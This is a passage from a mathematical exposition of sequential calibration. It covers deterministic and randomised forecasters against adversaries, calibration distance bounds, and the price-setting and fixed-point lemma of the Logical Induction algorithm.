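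At a fixed point $y$ of this map, $S(y)$ either is zero or points straight out of the triangle. If it points out, no part of the triangle lies beyond the line through $y$ perpendicular to $S(y)$, so $S(y)\cdot(x-y)$ can't be positive for any $x$ in the triangle. With two outcomes this is the earlier rule, since the bet is either zero or points outward at 0 or 1. The rest of the proof is the same, with vectors in place of numbers.

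Foster and Hart show that their result about outward-pointing vectors also implies Brouwer's theorem, so no weaker theorem would be enough to prove it. If $g$ is a continuous map from the set of forecasts to itself, applying the result to $g(p) - p$ gives a fixed point of $g$.

Kakade and Foster's original 2004 forecaster uses Brouwer's theorem more concretely. It divides the triangle into small triangles, shifts each of their corners by the average past error near that corner, and interpolates the shifts between corners. It then forecasts a fixed point of the resulting map. Apart from a term for the size of the small triangles, the average error on a Lipschitz test is at most $3\sqrt{|V|/T}$, where $|V|$ is the number of corners. Halving the size of the pieces multiplies $|V|$ by about 4 with three outcomes and by about 500 with ten, so the required number of rounds soon becomes very large.

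Vovk, Nouretdinov and colleagues extended the betting version to several outcomes in *Defensive forecasting for linear protocols*. Marx and Kuleshov (2024) allowed outcomes from any compact set, such as temperatures within a fixed range, in *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Arbitrary Sequences*. They describe a form of calibration by assigning an error vector to each round. This vector must be bounded, depend continuously on the forecast, and have an expected value of zero if the outcome is drawn from the forecast distribution. Some deterministic forecaster then keeps the squared length of the average error vector after $T$ rounds below $B/T$, where $B$ is the largest squared length of a single error vector. A suitable forecast always exists, but finding it can be computationally hard, so they also offer faster approximate methods with weaker guarantees.

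### Why calibration with many outcomes is hard to compute

Hazan and Kakade showed in 2012, in *(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard*, that this difficulty is probably unavoidable. They divided the set of forecasts into pieces and measured precision by the size $\varepsilon$ of the pieces. Suppose that for every $\varepsilon$ some algorithm achieves an average weak calibration error of $\varepsilon^c$, for a fixed $c > 0$, in total computing time polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ and the number of outcomes. Then a randomized algorithm could compute approximate Nash equilibria of two-player games in polynomial time.

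A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, possibly randomised, in which neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In an approximate equilibrium, neither can gain more than a small amount by doing so. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding one to any requested precision. The problem is as hard as any in the class PPAD, and most complexity theorists believe that some problems in PPAD have no efficient solution.

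The reduction makes the forecasting algorithm solve the game without knowing its payoffs.

1. In each round, the algorithm forecasts the pair of moves that the two players will make. If each player has $d$ possible moves, there are $d^2$ outcomes.
2. Each player chooses an approximately best reply to the forecast of the other's move. Best replies can jump when the forecast changes slightly, so the player averages them over nearby forecasts, which makes the reaction continuous.
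3. The algorithm sees the moves and makes its next forecast.
4. At the end, one picks a round at random, rounds its forecast to a nearby corner of the subdivision, and returns the players' replies to it.

As with the commuters, calibration forces most forecasts to be close to the players' actual behaviour. Each player therefore replies almost optimally to something close to what the other does, which is an approximate equilibrium. Hazan and Kakade proved that, with probability above one half, neither player can gain more than $4F + 22\,d\,\varepsilon^{1/3}$ by deviating, where $F$ is the bound on the calibration error. The second term shrinks slowly as $\varepsilon$ falls. With three moves per player ($d = 3$), it is below 0.1 only when $\varepsilon$ is below about $3.5 \times 10^{-9}$, so the theorem concerns growth rates and doesn't show that any particular small problem is hard.

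The result also doesn't affect forecasts of rain or no rain. It rules out algorithms whose running time stays polynomial as the number of outcomes grows, and with two outcomes the forecaster can always search by repeated halving.

### Distance from calibration

Continuous tests evaluate a forecaster by weighting his errors. The distance from calibration, introduced in 2023, instead measures how far the forecasts would have to move to be perfectly calibrated in the classical sense. For a given record, it is the minimum of $\sum_t |p_t - q_t|$ over all sequences $q_1, \dots, q_T$ that would have been perfectly calibrated on the same outcomes.

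If the forecasts alternate between 50.01% and 49.99% and Dawid's adversary responds to them, the total absolute error is about $T/2$. But if $T$ is even, moving every forecast to 50% makes the record perfectly calibrated, so the distance is at most $0.0001\,T$. The distance never exceeds the total absolute error, because replacing each forecast value with the frequency of rain on the days it was issued also makes the record perfectly calibrated.

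The new measure, the distance from calibration, is closely related to Lipschitz tests, which weight each forecast's error by a function $w$ of the forecast with values between −1 and 1 and a slope of at most 1. A perfectly calibrated sequence has a weighted error of zero. Moving a forecast by some amount changes its weighted error by at most twice that amount, so the weighted error on any such test is at most twice the distance from calibration.

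Qiao and Zheng (2024), in *On the Distance from Calibration in Sequential Prediction*, proved a bound in the opposite direction, up to an extra term of order $\sqrt T$. They used it to show that some randomised forecaster can keep the expected distance to order $\sqrt T$ against every adversary. Their proof didn't give a method for constructing this forecaster, and they asked for an efficient deterministic method.

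Arunachaleswaran and colleagues (2024) gave a very simple algorithm in *An Elementary Predictor Obtaining $2\sqrt{T}+1$ Distance to Calibration*. One can understand it by comparing the forecaster with an imaginary rival who sees each outcome before announcing his forecast. The rival forecasts from the grid $0, \tfrac1m, \tfrac2m, \dots, 1$ and keeps a running total of his errors at each point.

The total at 0 can't be negative and the total at 1 can't be positive, so there are always two neighbouring points where the lower one's total is at least zero and the upper one's is at most zero. The rival announces the upper point if it rains and the lower point if it stays dry. Each announcement moves one total toward zero by at most 1, so every total stays between −1 and 1. With $m+1$ grid points, his total absolute error is at most $m+1$, and so is the distance of his forecasts from perfect calibration.

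The real forecaster can't see the outcome, but he can work out the same two points from the past. He announces either of them, for example always the lower. His forecast then differs from the rival's by at most $1/m$ in each round, or $T/m$ in total. His distance from calibration is therefore at most

$$m + 1 + \frac Tm ,$$

which is $2\sqrt T + 1$ for $m = \sqrt T$. After a million rounds the bound is 2,001, so one could make the record perfectly calibrated by moving the forecasts by about 0.002 on average.

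The kernel forecaster achieves the same rate with a larger constant. Under Vovk's kernel, every test with values between −1 and 1 and a slope of at most 1 has a squared norm of at most 2, so its weighted error is at most $\sqrt{8T/3}$. Qiao and Zheng's relation then gives a distance of order $\sqrt T$. The grid method is much easier to run because it needs no kernel or search for a zero.

Qiao and Zheng proved that an adversary can force an expected distance from calibration of order $T^{1/3}$, which left a gap below the upper bound of $2\sqrt T + 1$. Ji and Gu's lower bound of order $\sqrt T$ on smooth calibration error closes the gap for deterministic forecasters, because the distance is at least half the smooth calibration error. Deterministic forecasters therefore can't improve on the upper bound by more than a constant factor.

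Coin flips are not enough to force such a distance. If the adversary promises to flip a fair coin, always forecasting 50% gives a distance of order $\sqrt T$ by chance. Qiao and Zheng found a strategy that keeps the expected distance to order $(\log T)^{3/2}$ under the same promise. It does better than always forecasting the true probability, so a smaller distance from calibration doesn't always mean more truthful forecasts.

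Researchers have also begun to study how to measure the distance for a fixed prediction rule on a random sample, with no adversary. *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026) bounds how far the distance on a sample of $m$ cases can exceed the true average distance. The proof groups the predictions into $k$ classes, which adds an error of order $1/k$ from the grouping and one of order $\sqrt{k/m}$ from chance. With $k$ near $m^{1/3}$, both errors are of order $m^{-1/3}$, so reducing the bound by a factor of ten takes about a thousand times as many cases.

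## Random rounding and what separates the two kinds of calibration

The kernel forecaster passes every continuous test against Dawid's adversary but fails the two-bin test. A small amount of randomness is enough to fix this. Kakade and Foster showed that a forecaster who passes all continuous tests becomes classically calibrated, up to an error no larger than the grid spacing, if he rounds each forecast at random to a nearby grid point.

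### Rounding at random

Suppose the grid consists of tenths and the deterministic forecast is 0.47. The forecaster announces 0.5 with probability 0.7 and 0.4 with probability 0.3, so the average announcement is still 0.47. The nearer of the two grid points is the more likely to be announced.

| Deterministic forecast | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of announcing 0.4 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
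| Chance of announcing 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Chance of announcing 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |

The chance of announcing 0.5 rises linearly from 0 to 1 as the forecast goes from 0.4 to 0.5, then falls linearly back to 0 at 0.6. This tent function is one of the continuous tests that the deterministic forecast passes. Ordinary rounding to the nearest tenth is not continuous. It announces 0.5 for every forecast from 0.45 up to 0.55 and 0.4 for forecasts just below 0.45, so an adversary who makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below 0.45 still wins.

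For the general argument, let $\Delta$ be the spacing of the grid and $w_v(p)$ the chance that a forecast of $p$ becomes the grid point $v$. If the forecaster announces $v$, the error is $x_t - v$. The expected error that round $t$ adds to the total for $v$ is therefore

$$w_v(p_t)(x_t - v) = w_v(p_t)(x_t - p_t) + w_v(p_t)(p_t - v).$$

The first term on the right is the error of the deterministic forecast, weighted by a tent function. Its average over the rounds goes to zero because the forecaster is continuously calibrated. The second term comes from the rounding. For a forecast of 0.47, it is $0.3 \times 0.07 = 0.021$ at 0.4 and $0.7 \times (-0.03) = -0.021$ at 0.5. It is largest when the forecast is halfway between two grid points, where its size is $\Delta/4$ at each.

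The forecaster's actual draws differ from these expected values by chance. Because the adversary chooses the outcome without seeing the draw, the differences behave like winnings from fair bets, and their average goes to zero with probability one. In the long run, the absolute calibration score is therefore at most $\Delta/2$. For a test that picks out an interval of forecasts, the bound is $\Delta/4$, because the two rounding errors cancel unless an edge of the interval separates the two grid points. Kakade and Foster state the simpler bound $\Delta$. V'yugin says in *An application of the Foster-Vohra method of calibration to stock market games* that their result also holds when the outcomes are any numbers between 0 and 1, such as scaled share prices.

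The forecaster doesn't need to pass every continuous test for this. With $m = 1/\Delta$, he needs only the $m+1$ tents of the grid, and he can give those to the kernel method as its list of tests. The weights of the tents at any forecast add up to 1, so the sum of their squares is at most 1 and the accumulated errors satisfy $Q_T \le T$. The luck of the draws adds at most $T/2$ to a similar sum of squares, on average. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the expected absolute score is then at most

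$$\frac{\Delta}{2} + \left(1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\right)\sqrt{\frac{m+1}{T}} .$$

On a grid of tenths, this is about 0.068 after 100,000 rounds, of which 0.05 comes from the rounding. With the best grid, the total error is again of order $T^{2/3}$.

*Universal Algorithm for Online Trading Based on the Method of Calibration* (2012) gives a bound for single tests that holds with high probability instead of on average. After $n$ rounds, the part of the bound due to luck is $\sqrt{\tfrac n2 \ln \tfrac2\delta}$, and the bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. For 100,000 rounds and a probability of 99%, this part is about 0.005 per round. The paper then lets $\Delta$ shrink towards zero. It also covers tests that jump as information other than the forecast varies, such as a test for the days on which the forecast price exceeds yesterday's price. For that test, the forecaster has to randomly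 round yesterday's price as well as the forecast.

### Why the grid sets a limit

The bounds $\Delta/2$ and $\Delta/4$ can't be improved for a fixed grid. Vladimir V'yugin's *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* proves this for every randomised forecaster whose possible forecasts are at least $\Delta$ apart, not only those who round. In each round, the adversary sees the probability of each possible forecast but not which one is drawn. It makes the day dry if the chance of a forecast above 1/2 is more than 1/2, and rainy otherwise.

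Let $p^-$ be the highest possible forecast at or below 1/2, and $p^+$ the lowest above 1/2. On a dry day, the forecaster announces a number above 1/2 with probability more than 1/2, so the high bin's expected error is at most $-\tfrac12 p^+$, while the low bin's is at least $-\tfrac12 p^-$. The low bin's expected error therefore exceeds the high bin's by at least $\tfrac12(p^+ - p^-)$, which is at least $\Delta/2$. On a wet day, the low bin's expected error is at least $\tfrac12(1-p^-)$ and the high bin's is at most $\tfrac12(1-p^+)$, which gives the same gap. With probability one, the average errors in the two bins then differ by at least $\Delta/2$ in the long run, so at least one of them must be $\Delta/4$ or more in size.

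Random rounding achieves exactly this against V'yugin's adversary. On a grid of tenths, the two forecasts nearest the dividing line are 0.5 and 0.6. The deterministic forecasts approach 0.55, where rounding is equally likely to give either, and it rains on about 55% of the days. The random draw is almost independent of the weather, so it rains about 55% of the time after either forecast. Each forecast is off by 0.05, so the absolute score is 0.05, or $\Delta/2$. A randomised forecaster must therefore keep refining the grid for the score to go to zero.

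This adversary tailors the sequence to one forecaster. V'yugin (2007), in *On Calibration Error of Randomized Forecasting Algorithms*, constructs sequences that work against all forecasting algorithms of this kind at once. A probabilistic machine generates them, and V'yugin (2006) had already used it against deterministic forecasters in *On impossibility of sequential algorithmic forecasting*. The machine reads an endless series of fair coin tosses and turns it, bit by bit, into a series of outcomes. With probability close to one, no algorithm that rounds its forecasts with width $\Delta$ achieves an error much smaller than $\Delta$ on the output.

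The claim holds for most outputs of this machine, but not for all sequences. If it never rains, a forecaster who always announces 0 makes no error. The claim also fails for the raw coin tosses, because a forecaster who always says 50% is calibrated on them with probability one.

*On Sequences with Non-Learnable Subsequences* proves a stronger result by also allowing rules that select days according to the past weather. For any $\varepsilon > 0$, a machine of the same type produces, with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, a sequence with the following property. If a program can compute, after each initial stretch of the sequence, the chance that a randomised forecaster's next forecast is below 1/2, then some computable rule selects days on which his total error in one of the two bins, still divided by the number of all days, is infinitely often 1/16 or more. The bound of 1/16 doesn't depend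 on $\Delta$, so a finer grid doesn't help.

In a series of coin tosses, about half the outcomes contradict any forecaster by chance. The machine finds stretches with many such outcomes by running the forecaster's program, and occasionally it follows one of these stretches instead of tossing coins. A computable rule can select the contradictory days because the machine fixed the whole stretch in advance. The selection can consist entirely of wet days on which the forecaster favours a low number, or entirely of dry days on which he favours a high one.

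Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra had already proved that some randomised forecaster stays calibrated under all computable selection rules at once. V'yugin's result means that no program can compute that forecaster's odds. No program can compute the machine's own conditional probabilities either, since by Dawid's theorem a forecaster who announced them would be calibrated.

### What has to stay secret

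In Kakade and Foster's scheme, the forecast of 0.47 can be public. Only the random choice between 0.4 and 0.5 must stay hidden until the adversary has chosen the outcome. They call the scheme "almost deterministic" because an adversary who knows the forecast to within $\Delta$ still can't prevent calibration. A weather service could publish its deterministic forecasts and leave the random rounding to readers who want classical calibration.

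Kakade and Foster use this arrangement for repeated games, in which the players' own moves are the outcomes. In each round, a public forecast gives a probability for every combination of moves. Each player privately rounds the forecast at random and plays a best reply to the rounded forecast. The rounding probabilities change continuously with the forecast, and so do the players' probabilities of making each move. As in Hazan and Kakade's reduction, nearly all the forecasts must then be close to approximate Nash equilibria.

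The players' private draws matter because they make the moves independent. Under Kakade and Foster's process, the long-run frequencies of play approach mixtures of approximate Nash equilibria, since play may move from one equilibrium to another, perhaps infinitely often. Foster and Vohra had shown that players with classically calibrated forecasts approach the larger set of correlated equilibria, in which a shared signal may coordinate the moves.

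If the adversary sees the random draw before choosing the outcome, classical calibration fails again. Suppose the forecaster rounds to tenths. Dawid's adversary can make it rain exactly when the announced number is below 1/2, so the announcements fail the two-bin test.

The deterministic forecasts behind the announcements still do well in this game. For a forecast $p$ between 0.4 and 0.5, the chance of announcing 0.4, and therefore of rain, is $5 - 10p$. This equals $p$ at $p = 5/11$, or about 45.5%, and because the chance of rain depends continuously on $p$, the forecasts settle near that value. It rains on about 45.5% of the days, so the forecasts are right on average. The announcements nevertheless have an absolute score of about 0.55, because it rains on every day with an announcement of 0.4 and on no day with an announcement of 0.5.

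Foster and Hart use the term "leaky forecasts" for this situation and show that smooth calibration can still be guaranteed, because a deterministic procedure can achieve it and has no random draw to leak. Their procedure can work with a finite list of possible forecasts and use only a fixed number of recent rounds, provided one accepts a small fixed error and limits the slope of the tests.

Randomly rounded forecasts still approximately pass continuous tests even if the adversary sees them before choosing the outcomes. Suppose a test function $w$ has values between 0 and 1 and a slope of at most $L$. Rounding moves the deterministic forecast $p$ by at most $\Delta$. This changes the weight by at most $L\Delta$ and the error by at most $\Delta$, so the weighted error changes by at most $(1+L)\Delta$. The deterministic forecasts pass the test on every sequence of outcomes, including one the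 adversary chose after seeing the random draws, so the average weighted error of the rounded forecasts is at most $(1+L)\Delta$ in the long run.

This bound is useful only if the grid is fine enough for the test. For a tent of slope 10, the bound is 1.1 on a grid of tenths, which is useless, and 0.011 on a grid of thousandths. Foster and Hart point out that Foster's 1999 rule is robust in the same way, since it also randomises only between two close forecasts, such as 29.99% and 30.01%.

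### Two forecasts instead of a draw

The forecaster can also keep the bins without randomizing if he may announce both neighbouring values. *Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022) studies the following game.

1. The forecaster announces two probabilities that are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart, for example 0.4 and 0.5.
2. The adversary sees both and chooses the outcome.
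3. If it rains, the day counts as one with a forecast of 0.5. If it stays dry, it counts as one with a forecast of 0.4.

The forecaster can equally well announce the interval from 0.4 to 0.5. His error is then the distance from the outcome to the interval, and the day counts toward the record of the endpoint nearer the outcome. The interval's width must be limited, because otherwise he could announce the interval from 0 to 1 every day and never make an error.

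The imaginary rival in the previous section chose between two neighbouring grid points after seeing the outcome. The forecaster can announce the same two points, and the scoring rule then counts the round at the upper point if it rains and at the lower point if it is dry. Suppose the accumulated error is 0.3 at 0.4 and $-0.2$ at 0.5. Rain adds 0.5 to the upper total, making it 0.3, and a dry day subtracts 0.4 from the lower total, making it $-0.1$. As with the rival, the absolute calibration score after $T$ rounds on $m+1$ grid points is at most $(m+1)/T$, which is 0.011 after 1,000 rounds on a grid of tenths.

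Gupta and Ramdas use a variant of Foster's rule, with the midpoints of bins as forecasts, and ignore the first $\varepsilon$ of the calibration score. The rest shrinks in proportion to $1/T$. They also prove that ordinary randomised forecasters, judged with the same allowance, can't guarantee a rate better than $1/\sqrt T$. The proof shows that a suitable adversary exists but doesn't construct one. This lower bound holds $\varepsilon$ fixed while $T$ grows, so it applies to a different problem from Qiao and Valiant's, which allows no slack.

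Announcing two forecasts gives a faster rate because whichever outcome the adversary picks moves one of the totals in the right direction. A forecaster who draws at random sometimes picks the wrong neighbour, and these errors accumulate like the steps of a random walk. Gupta and Ramdas compare the advantage of two forecasts to the "power of two choices" in computer science. If $n$ balls are thrown into $n$ bins at random, the fullest bin holds roughly $\log n$ balls. If each ball instead goes into the emptier of two random bins, the fullest holds about $\log\log n$.

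They admit that the gain can seem puzzling, because forecasters were already using bins and one wouldn't expect reporting the whole bin instead of its midpoint to help much. They think "30%, give or take a little" is about as useful to a layman as "30%". Reporting a bin also resembles how a bookmaker buys and sells the same ticket at slightly different prices.

But the scoring is generous, because the weather itself helps decide which group a day belongs to, which Dawid's rules for selecting days prohibit. The days that count as 0.5 are the wet days with an announcement of 0.4–0.5 and the dry days with one of 0.5–0.6. It may have rained on half the days in that group, but nobody can tell in the morning whether today will be one of them. The traveller with the umbrella can still rely on the weaker property from the previous section. If he always reads the lower number, his forecasts are never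 more than one grid step from a nearly perfectly calibrated sequence.

### The protocols side by side

In the table, $\Delta$ is the spacing of the grid, "score" means the absolute calibration score, and the guarantees hold against every adversary.

| What the forecaster announces | What the adversary sees first | Tests | Randomness needed | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One deterministic forecast | the forecast | bins | would have to be added | none; the score can stay at 1/2 or more |
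| One deterministic forecast | the forecast | continuous | no | the error on every test goes to zero |
| A random draw from an ever finer grid | the odds, but not the draw | bins | yes | the score goes to zero |
| A deterministic forecast, randomly rounded | the unrounded forecast and the odds | bins | yes, a hidden draw between two neighbours | the long-run score is at most $\Delta/2$, the best possible for a fixed grid |
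| The same, but the draw leaks | the rounded forecast | bins | yes, but a leaked draw is useless | none; the score can stay at 1/2 or more |
| The same, but the draw leaks | the rounded forecast | continuous, with slope at most $L$ | no | the long-run error is at most $(1+L)\Delta$ |
| Two neighbouring forecasts, or the interval between them | both forecasts | bins, using the forecast nearer the outcome | no | the score shrinks like $1/T$, apart from a fixed allowance in Gupta and Ramdas's version |

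## How a logical inductor sets its prices

Unlike tomorrow's weather, the 87,653rd digit of $\pi$ is already fixed and can be found by computation alone. Someone who hasn't done the computation can still be unsure whether the digit is a 7. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) calls this logical uncertainty and describes an algorithm that assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language, including sentences about the algorithm's own probabilities. The algorithm sets prices much as the deterministic forecaster does against a sceptic's continuous bets, but for many sentences and many bettors at once.

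Ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about logical facts. If one statement implies another, a coherent forecaster must consider the second at least as probable as the first. A true statement about the digits of $\pi$ follows from any statement, including $1+1=2$, so the forecaster must be as certain of it as of $1+1=2$. The betting version of coherence is equally strict. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) cites Ellery Eells's observation that a bookmaker can guarantee a profit by knowing one logical fact that the forecaster doesn't. A proof search with a time limit cannot replace probabilities. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, points out that such a search only separates the statements it proves in time from all others.

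Garrabrant and colleagues weaken the betting condition in two ways. They consider only bettors who compute their bets efficiently, and they require only that the prices keep such bettors from winning unlimited amounts at limited risk. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that meets this condition. Their 2017 paper lists twelve properties, including calibration, that earlier writers had wanted from a reasoner with logical uncertainty. They designed the condition to secure only two of these, computability and resistance to efficient bettors, and found that the other ten follow.

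### Shares in sentences

A share in a sentence pays \$1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents expresses a probability of 75%. Garrabrant and colleagues define a market as a computable sequence that gives every sentence a rational price between 0 and 1 on each day. In the market they construct, only finitely many sentences have a nonzero price on any one day, so each day's prices fit in a finite list.

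The deductive process determines what the shares are worth. It is a program that outputs a finite set of sentences $D_n$ on day $n$ and never withdraws a sentence. In the standard example, $D_n$ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most $n$ characters. One can think of the process as a community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to a public database.

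Many shares remain unsettled for a long time, and some forever, because the axioms neither prove nor refute the sentence. In the meantime, the theory values them in every world that is still plausible. A world labels each sentence true or false. It is plausible on day $n$ if it makes every sentence in $D_n$ true and respects the meanings of "and", "or" and "not". It doesn't have to respect arithmetic, so a world in which $1+1=2$ is false stays plausible until the deductive process rules it out. Because the standard is so low, a computer can check it for any finite set of sentences. As $D_n$ grows, worlds are permanently ruled out.

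### Orders written as formulas

A trader is a program that writes one order each day. The order, like the sceptic's $S(p)$ in the weather game, is a formula for how many shares to buy or sell at any prices the market might set that day. A trader is efficient if the time it takes to write the order for day $n$ grows no faster than some polynomial in $n$.

The number of shares must be what Garrabrant and colleagues call an expressible feature, which is a formula built from rational constants and the prices of any sentences on any days up to and including today. The formula can use addition, multiplication, the maximum of two values, and a "safe" reciprocal, $1/\max(1,x)$. The safe reciprocal always lies between 0 and 1, whereas an ordinary one grows without limit near zero. Other operations can be built from these, for example $\min(x,y) = -\max(-x,-y)$.

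Suppose a trader compares a sentence $\phi$ with its double negation, "not not $\phi$". It takes the difference between their prices in dollars, buys that many shares of the cheaper one, and sells the same number of the other. At prices of 40 and 55 cents, it buys 0.15 shares of $\phi$ for 6 cents and sells 0.15 shares of "not not $\phi$" for 8.25 cents. The two holdings cancel in every plausible world, so the trader keeps 2.25 cents whatever $\phi$ means.

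In general, let $T_n[\phi]$ be the number of shares of $\phi$ in the order, with a negative number for a sale. Let $\mathbb P_n(\phi)$ be the price, and let $\mathbb W(\phi)$ be 1 if $\phi$ is true in the world $\mathbb W$ and 0 if it is false. The order then gains

$$\sum_\phi T_n[\phi]\,\bigl(\mathbb W(\phi) - \mathbb P_n(\phi)\bigr)$$

in that world. Each term is a stake times a forecast error, as in the weather game.

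In one of the paper's examples, a trader buys four shares of $1+1=2$ at 90 cents each. It also sells three shares of $1+1\neq 2$ at 5 cents each and one share of Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is a sum of two primes) at 98 cents. It pays a net \$2.47. In a world where ordinary arithmetic holds, it gains 53 cents if the conjecture is true and \$1.53 if it is false.

### What it means to exploit the market

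A trader's net worth in a given world is its cash plus the value of its shares in that world. The trader exploits the market if the set of its net worths, across all days and all worlds plausible on each day, has a lower bound but no upper bound.

Suppose the market sells $1+1=2$ at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. Suppose also that the sentence first appears in the deductive process on day 100, and that nothing before then rules out its being false. On day 99, the trader's plausible net worth still ranges from $-\$49.50$ to \$49.50. From day 100 on, the sentence is true in every plausible world, so the trader's net worth is 50 cents times the number of days. The trader exploits the market because this net worth never falls below $-\$49.50$ and grows without bound.

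If the trader instead buys a sentence that the axioms never settle, the trader's plausible net worth on day $n$ runs from $-n/2$ to $n/2$ dollars. The trader doesn't exploit the market, because its possible loss also grows without limit.

A trader can exploit a market even if the deductive process never settles any sentence the trader buys. Suppose the axioms prove "$\phi$ or $\psi$" but neither one alone. Ten shares of $\phi$ at 20 cents and ten of $\psi$ at 30 cents cost \$5. Once the deductive process lists "$\phi$ or $\psi$", at least one is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least \$10. A trader who can keep buying at these prices exploits the market.

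A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, relative to a deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. The criterion concerns only the long run, so a market that priced $1+1=2$ at 50 cents for its first million days could still satisfy it. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for every deductive process, some computable market satisfies the criterion.

### Why orders must be continuous

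The market's prices are supposed to leave the traders no way to profit, but the traders' orders depend on the prices. If those orders are discontinuous in the prices, suitable prices may not exist. The sceptic left the forecaster no safe price by buying rain tickets below 50 cents and selling them otherwise, and a trader can do the same to the market with shares in a sentence. The trader gains at least 50 cents per share if it buys and the sentence is true, or if it sells and the sentence is false. If the sentence states that its own price is below 50 cents, the trader is certain to make this profit.

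A trader can't place this order, because expressible features are built from continuous parts and combining them can't produce a jump. A trader can still come close by replacing the jump with a steep line, as in the softened version of Dawid's adversary. Garrabrant and colleagues interpret the restriction to mean that traders can read prices only with finite precision.

The restriction applies only to prices. The program that writes the order may respond abruptly to anything else it can compute in time, such as the date or whether the deductive process has proved some lemma.

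### The fixed-point lemma

The lemma states that, given any order $T$ for day $n$ and fixed earlier prices, the market can set that day's prices so that $T$ makes no profit in any world, plausible or not. The proof has five steps.

1. Let $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_k$ be the sentences in which the order trades. Their possible prices $p = (p_1, \dots, p_k)$ fill the cube $[0,1]^k$. Every other sentence gets the price 0.
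2. Write $T_i(p)$ for the number of shares of $\phi_i$ that the order buys at prices $p$. Define a map $F$ that adds this demand to the price and cuts the result off at 0 and 1:

$$F_i(p) = \max\bigl(0,\ \min(1,\ p_i + T_i(p))\bigr).$$

3. The map $F$ is continuous because $T$ is, and it sends the cube into itself. By Brouwer's theorem it has a fixed point $p^*$, where $F(p^*) = p^*$.
4. If the order buys $\phi_i$ at these prices, then $p^*_i + T_i(p^*)$ is greater than $p^*_i$. Only the cutoff at 1 can bring the sum back to $p^*_i$, so $p^*_i = 1$. By the same reasoning, $p^*_i = 0$ if the order sells $\phi_i$.
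5. A share bought at 1 pays at most 1, and a share sold at 0 brings in nothing but may cost the trader 1 later. Each term $T_i(p^*)\,(\mathbb W(\phi_i) - p^*_i)$ is therefore zero or negative, and so is their sum.

Adding a number of shares to a price makes no economic sense, and the paper calls this an "odd property" of the map. The map only has to raise a price when the trader buys and lower it when the trader sells. Cutting each sum off at 0 and 1 gives the nearest point of the cube, so the argument is the same as Foster and Hart's for forecasts of rain, snow or dry weather, with a cube in place of the triangle. When there is only one sentence to price, the argument reduces to finding a zero of $S(p)$.

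As an example, let $p$ be the price of $\phi$ and $q$ the price of "not $\phi$". A trader buys $1-p-q$ shares of each, or sells if this number is negative. If $p+q$ were below 1 at a fixed point, the trader would buy both, so both prices would have to be 1, contradicting $p+q<1$. If $p+q$ were above 1, the trader would sell both, so both prices would have to be 0, which is again a contradiction. The fixed points are therefore exactly the prices with $p+q=1$. The rule that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1 comes from this trader's order, since the lemma itself contains no logic. Other traders' orders determine how the total of 1 is split between $p$ and $q$.

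Because the lemma covers every world, it doesn't matter how or when the truth of the sentences comes out. Some of the sentences may even be about the prices the market is setting that day.

### MarketMaker, or how to stop one trader

Brouwer's theorem doesn't locate the fixed point, which may be irrational. For example, an order for $1-2p^2$ shares has its only fixed point at $p = \sqrt{1/2} \approx 0.70711$, which a market of rational prices can't match exactly. The algorithm's first subroutine, MarketMaker, therefore looks for rational prices at which day $n$'s order earns at most $2^{-n}$ dollars in every world. On day 10, a price of 0.707 is close enough for the example order.

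Such prices always exist. For each way of making the $k$ sentences true or false, the order's profit is a continuous function of the prices, so the maximum of these finitely many profits is also continuous. This maximum is at most zero at the fixed point, so it stays below $2^{-n}$ in some neighbourhood of that point, and every neighbourhood contains rational prices. MarketMaker goes through the finite lists of rational prices, computes the maximum profit for each, and stops at the first list that meets the bound.

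Consider a trader in one sentence whose demand at price $p$ is

$$\frac{0.5-p}{0.01}$$

shares, but never more than one share bought or sold. Suppose the price misses 0.5 by a small distance $\delta$. If it is too low, the trader buys $100\delta$ shares and gains $0.5+\delta$ on each if the sentence is true. If it is too high, the trader sells the same number and gains the same amount on each if the sentence is false. Either way, the largest possible profit is $100\delta\,(0.5+\delta)$, and this may not exceed $2^{-n}$.

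| Day | Profit allowed | Largest distance from 0.5 | Shares traded at that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.0098 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.00062 | 0.062 |
| 10 | 0.00098 | 0.00002 | 0.002 |
| 20 | 0.00000095 | 0.00000002 | 0.000002 |

On day 10, the price must lie within about 0.00002 of 0.5. If a trader instead switches abruptly from buying to selling at a price of 0.5, the trader's largest possible profit is at least 0.5 at every price, so from day 2 on, MarketMaker's search would never end.

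Over the first $n$ days, the trader gains at most $\tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \dots + 2^{-n}$ dollars, which is less than 1. This bound holds in every world, so the trader can't exploit the market relative to any deductive process. MarketMaker doesn't use the deductive process.

### Why one trader's losses can hide another's gains

MarketMaker handles one order per day, but a logical inductor has to resist infinitely many traders. Adding up their orders and treating the sum as a single trader's order does not work, because MarketMaker would limit only their total profit.

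Suppose each day brings a new sentence that the deductive process confirms the day after. Trader A always buys one share of it, and trader B sells $2p$ shares at price $p$. Their combined demand is $1-2p$, which is zero at 50 cents. At that price, A gains 50 cents a day and B loses the same amount. Their combined profit is zero, which satisfies MarketMaker's requirement, but A still exploits the market.

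Limiting B's losses solves this. With a budget of \$10, B has to stop trading after 20 days. Only A's order then remains, and because A buys at any price, the only fixed point is \$1, where A gains nothing.

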